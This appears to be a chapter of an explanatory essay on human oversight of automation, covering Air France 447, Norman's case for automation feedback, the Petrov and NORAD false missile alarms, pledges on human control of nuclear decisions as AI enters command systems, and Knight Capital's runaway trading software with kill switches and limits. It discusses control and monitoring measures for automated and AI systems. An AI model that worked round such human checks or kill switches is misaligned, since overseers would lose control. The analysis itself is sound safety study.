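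Shock explains the flying pilot's actions in the first few seconds better than his actions in the rest of the minute. BEA could not establish why he kept raising the nose. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, may have half-consciously carried out his earlier plan to climb, or may have had no attention left for altitude. He never told the monitoring pilot what he was trying to do.

Both co-pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months. They knew the scenario in advance, and the simulator displayed no failure messages, whereas the real failure produced a rapid series of them. They had therefore practised the response without having to work out that it was needed.

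Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) investigated this weakness in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that pilots must regularly practise: a stall, an engine failure on take-off and a sudden change of wind near the ground. The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The researchers concluded that pilots may be learning routines that work mainly in training sessions.

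That is good evidence that surprise impairs pilots, but it does not explain why this crew crashed. Other crews had been surprised by the loss of their airspeed readings in cruise before 2009. According to the BEA, they too failed to carry out the emergency procedure, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Yet they stayed close to their flight paths, whereas this crew made a long climb into a stall.

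### What the cockpit displays left out

The flight control computers' check for the blockage of several probes worked, but the pilots received no message that their speed readings were unreliable. The central display listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

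The pilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. About 50 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression that they had speed, and he cut the engines to idle. The aircraft was shaking. On an A330 this happens only near a stall, but some of the co-pilots' training had also associated such shaking with excessive speed.

Other cues were misleading. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and reappeared several times without anyone touching it. When the stall warning began, the flight director's horizontal bar indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly, and he may have followed it. The crew had not started the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which includes switching the flight director off.

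The monitoring pilot also had little information to work with. Each pilot has a separate sidestick and cannot easily see what the other is doing with theirs, especially at night. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, which made any new sound easier to miss. No display showed the angle of attack, and after the loss of the speed limits no visual signal specifically indicated a stall.

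Poor feedback explains only part of the accident. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and had recovered before the continuous stall warning began. The warning sounded for almost a minute, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend. His requests were imprecise, but BEA judged that they would have been sufficient if his colleague had fully acted on them. The well-known fault in the stall warning appeared only when the aircraft was already deep in the stall, so it did not cause the stall, though it may have ruined a small remaining chance of recovery.

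The crews in the earlier incidents were also surprised and also failed to use the procedure, so the sustained nose-up inputs distinguish flight 447. The best explanation for such unsuitable inputs is that the pilots had never been taught the skill they needed, and the best explanation for nobody correcting them in time is poor feedback. The third explanation, that the pilots had lost skills they once had, has the weakest evidence.

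The earlier incidents were also near misses, and the industry acted on only part of what they revealed, as the nuclear industry had with Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the probes with another model, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The new probes would fail less often, but nobody addressed the crews' repeated failure to use the procedure. The manufacturer, airline and regulators assumed that having a procedure kept the risk under control.

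### Norman's case for better feedback

Twenty years before the accident, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that such failures occurred because automation gave the people supervising it too little feedback. He thought automation worked well in normal conditions and that critics were wrong to blame too much of it. He supported his argument with three cases from aviation.

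In 1985 an outer engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could no longer do so. The aircraft then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

In the second case, a flight engineer noticed that the fuel level in one tank was falling, although the engines were drawing from another. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to one side and had the autopilot switched off. The aircraft tended to roll because a leak had left one side about 2,000 pounds lighter. The autopilot had been compensating for the difference. All three crew members could have seen the wheel turning, but nobody noticed until the engineer spoke. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay, the engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had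 read the report of the incident.

In the remaining case, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, and perhaps died, during the approach. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no reply, but he was not alarmed because this captain rarely replied to anyone. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman took this as evidence that a lack of communication can cause such failures even without automation.

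He then asked readers to imagine a captain who hands the aircraft to the first officer instead of to the autopilot. As the engine weakened, the first officer would probably mention that the aircraft needed more and more correction. The captain would be doing no more of the flying than with an autopilot, but would learn about the problem much earlier.

Norman argued that automation is most dangerous at an intermediate level, when it can take over routine work but cannot handle every abnormality or explain what it is doing. He thought designers should make it either simpler or more capable. Designers often leave out feedback because the equipment works without it and only the human supervisor needs it. Norman wanted automation to keep people informed continuously without irritating them, as good colleagues do. He did not think more alarms would help, because crews already had too many. He wrote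 that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was correcting unusually hard, but nobody knew how to make one recognise and explain every kind of anomaly.

After investigating flight 447, BEA asked regulators to consider a dedicated warning for such failures and an angle-of-attack display. It also asked them to review whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on themselves, and whether the stall warning should keep working at very low measured speeds. These are specific repairs of the kind that Norman considered easy. Each would probably help the next crew with blocked probes, but none would help with an anomaly that the designers had not considered.

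Flight 447 differs from Norman's examples. An autopilot can report on an engine that weakens over many minutes, but Flight 447's probes iced up only a second or two before its autopilot disconnected. The crew needed a quick diagnosis, which a running commentary beforehand would not have provided. Even a perfect diagnosis would not have taught the pilot flying how gently to handle an aircraft at 35,000 feet. Norman's thought experiment is also more optimistic than his Cape Cod case, in which one person sat beside another without learning that something was badly wrong.

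### The airline safety record

The strongest evidence for cockpit automation is that airlines became much safer as they adopted it. Norman accepted this in 1989, when accident rates were already falling and newer aircraft needed two pilots instead of three. Rates have fallen much further since. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a fall of about 97%.

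Figures for single years fluctuate around this trend. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, ten of them fatal. That was 2.56 accidents per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023. Most were not disasters, since the count includes events such as serious injuries in turbulence.

Collections of accidents can give the opposite impression. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Thomas Sheridan and Eric Nadler, 2006) covers 37 accidents in aviation, other transport, industrial plants and elsewhere. Such a review helps explain how people and automation fail together, but it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented, as in the invented example in the first section. It also leaves out flights on which the crew took over from a failed autopilot and landed on time.

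As with Leveson's methods, the trend alone cannot show how much automation contributed to the fall in accident rates. Rates would have fallen somewhat even with 1970 cockpits, because engines, weather forecasts and crew training also improved.

A better comparison is between aircraft that fly in the same years, through the same airspace, with different amounts of automation. Airbus publishes figures showing that jets with the kind of computerised stall protection that flight 447 lost have far fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in the result, and the newer jets may also belong to richer airlines with better-trained crews. Still, the protection is meant to prevent this type of accident, which makes it more plausible that automation explains much of the difference.

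Automation would be worth keeping in the cockpit even if it had caused only part of the fall in risk. If it had halved the risk and other improvements had caused the rest of the fall, removing it today would double the number of deaths. The accident figures already include failed takeovers like the one on flight 447. These failures reduce the benefit of automation, but the overall death rate is so low that they are unlikely to have cancelled it.

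The same example showed that accidents can become rarer while people get worse at recovery. An airline would need to record how crews perform when the automation disconnects, including on flights that end safely, to notice this. The BEA found that pilots' reports of such events were often too vague to show how serious the events had been.

### Training for upsets and surprise

Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed within months of the accident. In it, pilots practiced flying at high altitude under alternate law, approaching a stall until the warning sounded, and landing without speed readings. The BEA also recommended that regulators require regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and that airlines include surprises in their training exercises.

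Regulators have since made upset prevention and recovery training standard for airline pilots. An upset is an unintended departure from the attitudes or speeds of normal flight, such as an extremely steep bank or a stall. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a rule that gave airlines until March 2019 to begin teaching pilots to recover from full stalls and upsets in simulators. European regulators introduced similar requirements. Manufacturers had to improve the simulators first, because many did not realistically reproduce how a stalled aircraft behaves.

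This training fills the skill gap that the flight 447 investigation exposed, but it may do less about surprise, because a pilot who arrives for an upset-recovery session expects an upset. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) tested a way to prepare pilots for surprise. Two groups of ten airline pilots practised similar control problems. One group knew what was coming, while the other had varied problems in an unpredictable order. The second group coped better with a new, unexpected problem. The groups were small and were tested in a simulator, so it is uncertain how long the benefit lasts or how far it carries over to real flights.

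It will take years of accident statistics to tell whether the new training works. Suppose that airlines make 40 million flights a year and that one in 10 million ends in a fatal loss of control, which is four such accidents a year on average. Even if training had no effect, about one year in four would have two or fewer by chance. A regulator who saw the number halve in the first year therefore could not be sure that the training was the cause.

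## The 1983 Soviet false missile alarm: a person judging a machine's warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the warning false, and no missile arrived. Unlike the pilots of flight 447, who had to take over when their automation disconnected, Petrov had to decide whether to believe a system that was still running.

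Everyone on duty would have noticed the alarm, but it was hard to judge because nearly all such alarms are false, while a true one would mean that a nuclear war had begun.

### What the computers reported and what Petrov knew

Petrov was in a bunker near Moscow that controlled Oko, a group of satellites designed to detect the hot exhaust of missile engines. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, so he probably knew its weaknesses better than most duty officers.

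Petrov took the first report for a computer error, and the four that followed did not change his mind. RFE/RL quotes him as saying, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Radar cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence of a false alarm until several minutes had passed.

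Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from cloud tops had registered on a satellite as a launch. A program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. Engineers corrected the fault by comparing the satellite's readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

Evidence for the false alarm comes from Petrov and from Yuri Votintsev, the general who first heard Petrov's report and who made the event public in 1998. But Petrov described what he thought that night, and how sure he was, in interviews about 15 or more years later, and people often remember their reasons as clearer than they were. Accounts also disagree about whether he kept the warning from his superiors or told them it was false. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, believes that the computer passed the alarm up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov called to insist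 it was wrong. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's own account.

Petrov also said that his superiors praised him, promised him a reward and then reprimanded him over paperwork. He thought the faults in the system had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. If so, the next officer who doubted a warning had less reason to say so.

### How close the alarm came to a launch

In popular accounts, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had reported an attack and left them a couple of minutes to decide. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Relations between the two countries were bad. Soviet agents abroad had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and less than four weeks before the alarm, the Soviet military had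 shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

Podvig disagrees, arguing that Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. At least three levels of command were above Petrov's centre, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. Even if none had, he thinks the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and would not have launched missiles before warheads exploded on Soviet soil. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations also said that retaliation requires confirmation from several sources.

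The dispute is about whether frightened leaders would have followed their own plans. Podvig's account is more specific than Blair's, and a launch was probably not imminent. But no Soviet leader ever had to follow those plans after the duty officer had confirmed an attack, and the higher levels were a strong defence only if they judged the evidence for themselves. Suppose that each of three levels would catch 90% of the false alarms that reached it. One false alarm in 1,000 would get past all three if they judged independently, but one in ten would if the upper two accepted the lowest level's judgement.

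### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a real attack comes on one day in a million, that the warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that it never misses an attack. A million days, or about 2,700 years, would look like this:

| | Days with an alarm | Days without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 0 |
| No attack | 1,000 | 998,999 |

Only one of the 1,001 alarms signals a real attack. The other 99.9% are false, even though the system is correct on 99.9% of peaceful days, because peaceful days are far more common than attacks. The frequency of attacks is called the base rate.

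A sensor can therefore work correctly and still produce a warning that should not be believed. The light that Oko's satellite detected was real, but it came from the sun. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon as it rose over Norway.

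Other evidence can change the estimate greatly. Petrov argued from the small number of missiles reported. If half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 100 would begin that way, the chance that such an alarm is real falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 50,000. A second sensor can be just as informative. Suppose ground radar also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently of the satellites, and never misses an attack. The chance that it raises a false alarm in the ten minutes after a false satellite alarm is one in 144,000. If the radar does report an attack within ten minutes of a satellite alarm, the probability that the attack is real rises from 0.1% to more than 99%.

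In a real attack, however, the officer would start with the same display and the same 0.1% probability that the alarm was real. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 1,000 times out of 1,001, but in the one real attack leaders would lose much of their warning time, which is less than half an hour for a missile from another continent. The alarm also raises the estimated probability of an attack 1,000-fold, which justifies checking urgently even though the alarm is probably false.

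How much an officer should doubt an alarm also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack on any given day of a crisis is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm is real about half the time. An officer therefore has the most reason to believe the system during a crisis, when believing a false alarm would be most dangerous.

Signal detection theory, discussed in the section on baggage screening, recommends a lower threshold for reporting a threat when a miss would do great harm. This advice is less useful here because a false alarm could also be catastrophic if leaders responded by launching missiles. Leaders can reduce both risks by getting better evidence and, while they wait for it, taking steps they can reverse, such as ordering crews into their bombers, rather than launching missiles, which they cannot call back.

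### The North American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, had three serious false alarms within seven months. On 9 November 1979 its computers showed a large Soviet attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed an attack either.

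Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles would have failed here, because the tape simulated the kind of massive strike he would have expected. Independent sensors exposed the error. Officers were also sceptical from the start because tension between the two countries was low, and the base-rate calculation supports their scepticism.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer. Podvig reconstructs it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) from declassified documents that sometimes give conflicting times.

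| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, sees two missiles on its display, then 200 |
| 2:27 | It orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | Bomber crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | The same command's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
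| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls in more senior officials |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

A computer chip worth 47 cents had been inserting the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD to the other command centres. NORAD sent these messages, which reported the number of incoming missiles, continuously to check that the circuits worked. The messages were a small example of what Perrow warned about, a useful extra feature that created a new way to fail. The fault had already produced displays of 2,020 and 9,000 missiles for a few seconds on 28 May. NORAD was investigating but had not found the cause. On 6 June, while its engineers were trying to reproduce the error, it recurred and bomber crews started their engines again.

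The officers had displays fed directly by some of the sensors, and these showed no attack. Podvig finds it hard to explain why they did not end the alarm sooner. By one account, staff at every command post were already convinced that the data were wrong when the duty officer called in more senior officials. Podvig thinks the checklists offered no way to record that the display could not be trusted, and the officers did not improvise one. The officers may also have shown some automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

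These alarms did not come as close to causing a launch as the missile counts suggest. According to Time, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in 1980 that automated warnings might occasionally mislead, but that there was no chance that anyone would take an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer information. Brown was defending his own department, but his description fits what happened. The officers took steps they could reverse, and the checks worked.

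As with Petrov's story, people's memories differ about the night call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to the 1979 alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits the later alarm better.

Real alarm rates were far higher than in the invented example. In 1979 and 1980, officers held between 1,500 and 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening to North America. None was an attack. Someone with that experience could expect the next alarm to be false without calculating the odds. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" in how officials handled such events.

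### A safeguard or a lucky shift

Orlando argues that human judgement has repeatedly prevented catastrophe and must remain central to nuclear decisions. His best example is Petrov, who asked whether five missiles made sense as an attack after the computer had classified a flash of light as a launch. A programmer could have added a rule about small attacks, but only after thinking of the problem, while a person can notice that a situation is odd without a rule for it.

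According to the journalist Don Sweeney, Petrov told BBC News thirty years after the alarm that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". He could not have known what his colleagues would have done, but if he was even roughly right, whether the alarm was reported as an attack depended on who was on duty.

A single good decision is very weak evidence of reliability. With 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%. Adding the alarm of 1979 and both alarms of June 1980 gives four successes out of four, which rules out only rates below about 47%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the cases are not a random sample. If an alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. The hundreds of alarms that officers dismissed each year are better evidence that the routine worked, but most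 were easy to judge and provide little evidence about the hard ones.

The North American cases suggest that people are a useful safeguard when they have independent evidence, enough time and permission to doubt the display. A person who only repeats the computer's conclusion adds almost no protection. An ordinary officer whose radar shows no missiles can recognize a false alarm without Petrov's knowledge of software. Podvig similarly concludes that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than how sophisticated the technology is. Officers who have learned to expect an attack at any minute will interpret every ambiguous signal with that expectation.

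Automation had mixed effects on the danger. Satellites can detect a launch minutes before radar can, which gives people more time to check, but the Oko satellite system also produced a false alarm that radar would not have. No accidental nuclear war has happened, so there is no accident rate for comparing the two effects.

### Public commitments on human control

On 3 January 2022, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint statement, published in full by the Russian news agency TASS, that each would maintain and strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The statement did not mention AI. Later that year, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out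 decisions about using nuclear weapons.

China and the United States made their first joint commitment on human control of nuclear weapons on 16 November 2024. President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and they objected to its vague language, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. India told a UN disarmament debate on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use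 Pledges* (2026).

Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, also reported that China, Russia and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control at their summit in Shenzhen. Their declaration of 19 November 2026 contains no such pledge. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Newsbomb's *Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί* (2026), a Greek report with the full text, notes that the declaration does not mention AI.

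Most of these commitments concern the final decision. The errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were all in the information a person would have used to make that decision. A government could let AI produce the warning without breaking any promise about the decision itself. Only the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly covers actions that inform the decision. An AI assessment could also be harder to check than the false numbers of 1980, because the officers at NORAD might not know how the system had reached it.

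It is unclear how far this has gone. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI had become integral to the command's mission of analysing data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were a lower priority than other military uses of AI.

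Governments have not agreed on what human control requires either. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because its terms have no agreed definitions and nobody is accountable for following it. He proposes technical talks on automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time to check a warning. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has asked China and the United States to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He warns that without one, both countries could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

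## Knight Capital: a trading failure faster than its supervisors

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a leading American stockbroker, began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The trading continued for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. People at Knight and at the New York Stock Exchange noticed the problem within minutes. Knight's staff left the software connected to the market while they looked for the fault, whereas officers in the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 had taken steps they could reverse while they checked the evidence. One of the staff's attempted repairs spread the fault to more machines.

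The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The missed server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100. The router had to count the shares it had bought so that it could stop when the customer's order was complete.

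The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS to take part. This code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with this flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server without it.

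Power Peg no longer worked properly. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. If anything activated the function, it would keep sending orders even after enough shares had been completed. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated it.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. The SEC thought such a check could have prevented the trading failure.

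Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. From about 8:01 until the opening, one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. In hindsight, the emails pointed directly to the problem. Whether an attentive employee would have seen that at the time depends on how many similar messages arrived on an ordinary morning.

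### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router, SMARS. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

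Knight first put its loss at $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, gives the firm's later figure of $461.1 million. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second.

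| If Knight had stopped after | Unwanted positions | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These are averages, and the early minutes probably cost less than the later ones. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reports that total trading on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it by the third, and about six times the average at 9:58. When the trading stopped, Knight did not yet know its final loss, which depended on the price it could get for the shares. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount.

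Senior staff saw a large position growing in one of Knight's accounts as soon as the market opened. That account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new trades were coming from. Their monitoring program gave no automatic warnings and did not display each account's limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a natural response to a fault that appears on the day of an update, and it would have helped if the new code had caused the fault. Instead, it reactivated Power Peg on those seven servers while flagged orders kept arriving, and a fault confined to one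 server became a correlated failure across all eight. The operators at Three Mile Island had also responded in a way that would have been sensible for a different fault.

### Stopping a failure without understanding it

Closer attention during the trading would have helped little, since people noticed the problem early. Greater technical skill would not have been enough either. Ten minutes would have been fast for an engineer to trace the fault to a change made seven years earlier in unused code, and at the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $100 million by then.

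But the failure was slow enough for people to respond. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, whereas the co-pilots of flight 447 had less than two. Knight could also have disconnected its router without knowing what was wrong with it, while a pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in flight. A former high-speed trader told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him.

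Disconnecting a trading system loses business, because it also stops genuine customers' orders. Suppose a ten-minute disconnection costs $1 million, and a manager who sees strange trading thinks there is a 5% chance that a runaway program is losing $10 million a minute. Taking ten minutes to diagnose the problem before disconnecting would cost $5 million on average, so the manager should disconnect at once, even though the alarm is probably false. Few people would make that calculation calmly for the first time while their firm was losing money, but a firm can make it in advance and give staff a rule. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

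An automatic limit could have stopped the orders sooner than any employee. The account in which the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At its average rate of growth, the position would have passed that limit in less than a second. Even if trading began at a hundredth of that rate, this would have taken only about 80 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. The same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been $140,000, plus any losses from orders already on their way to the market.

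Knight knew how to build such a control, since it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. But when its compliance staff reviewed the firm's safeguards in 2011, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

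Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, accept that automated trading has lowered costs and reduced human error, but warn that things go wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved". In the 45 minutes Knight's system took to send millions of orders, a clerk entering one every ten seconds would have sent 270. Knight's case therefore shows how automation can make a trading error larger, but not whether such errors have become rarer. That would require comparing the number of errors per million orders in manual and automated trading.

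### The 2026 Bayesian framework

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to illustrate a formula meant for automated systems in general, including AI agents:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

E means an average, P means a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula has the same three factors as the product in the first section, but the chance that a failure becomes harm now depends on the level of automation. It assumes that harm occurs only after a failure and that the level of automation does not change how often the system fails.

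| Symbol | Meaning | Value used for Knight | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level of automation, from 0 to 1 | About 0.9 | Judgement |
| P(H given F and A) | Chance that a failure (F) causes harm (H) at that level | 0.9 | Assumed equal to A |
| E[S given H] | Average severity (S) of the harm | $500 million | Assumed maximum exposure |
| E[Loss] | Average loss per software update | $440 million | Knight's first estimate of its actual loss |
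| P(F) | Chance that an update causes a failure | 0.98 | Calculated from the other values |

Only the $440 million loss comes from the accident itself. Srivastava and Sah divide it by 0.9 × $500 million to get a 98% chance of failure per update. If they had used the SEC's figure of $460 million, the result would have been 102%, which is impossible for a probability.

The calculation is wrong because it treats one very bad day as the average result of an update. If 98% of Knight's updates had failed like this, the firm would almost certainly not have survived two updates. A real estimate would also have to count the updates that caused no trouble. Suppose there had been 1,000 updates and one failed, costing $460 million. The average loss would be $460,000 per update, and a second technician who caught 90% of such mistakes would save an average of $414,000 per update. The formula is useful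 for such comparisons when somebody has counted the failures.

Srivastava and Sah also estimate the effect of better safeguards. They suppose that a kill switch, which cuts off a malfunctioning system, and human approval of unusual orders would lower A to 0.3 and the chance of harm to 15%. The expected loss would then fall to about $74 million. Better testing that cut the chance of failure to 10% would reduce the expected loss to $45 million. The 15% and 10% are assumptions too, so these results do not show which safeguard Knight should have chosen.

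The scale for A also has a problem, because a better kill switch can't lower the score of a system that decides for itself. Srivastava and Sah score a system on who makes its decisions, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures, and they take the highest of the three scores as A. A system that decides for itself scores 1 on the first measure, so its A stays at 1. It could fall to 0.3 only if a person decided on every order.

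More importantly for Knight, the framework assumes that automation doesn't change the average severity. A kill switch that worked after five minutes would probably have reduced Knight's loss from $460 million to about $51 million, rather than giving it an 85% chance of losing nothing. When damage builds up steadily, the total is roughly the loss per minute multiplied by the minutes before somebody or something stops it, so faster intervention mainly reduces the size of the harm. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that severity may vary with automation and leave the question to future research. They also concede that heavy automation may have discouraged Knight from testing its software, in which case automation would have affected the chance of failure too.

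### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

A firm can place limits inside its own systems. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that leave a router with those that enter it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has bought 2,000, the program should stop. Like the symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island, this check does not require knowing the cause. A limit must also cover the right cases. Knight capped the prices at which SMARS could trade, but the cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that were received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble.

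Exchanges had their own protection, single-stock circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share after a sharp price movement to give buyers and sellers time to settle on a reasonable price. According to CMS's *SEC* (2012), SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that these had halted trading in some stocks and limited the impact of Knight's error. But they did not prevent most of Knight's loss. The Industry Working Group (2012), formed by exchanges, brokers and investment firms after the accident, explained that most prices had not moved far enough to trigger them, despite Knight's enormous trading volumes.

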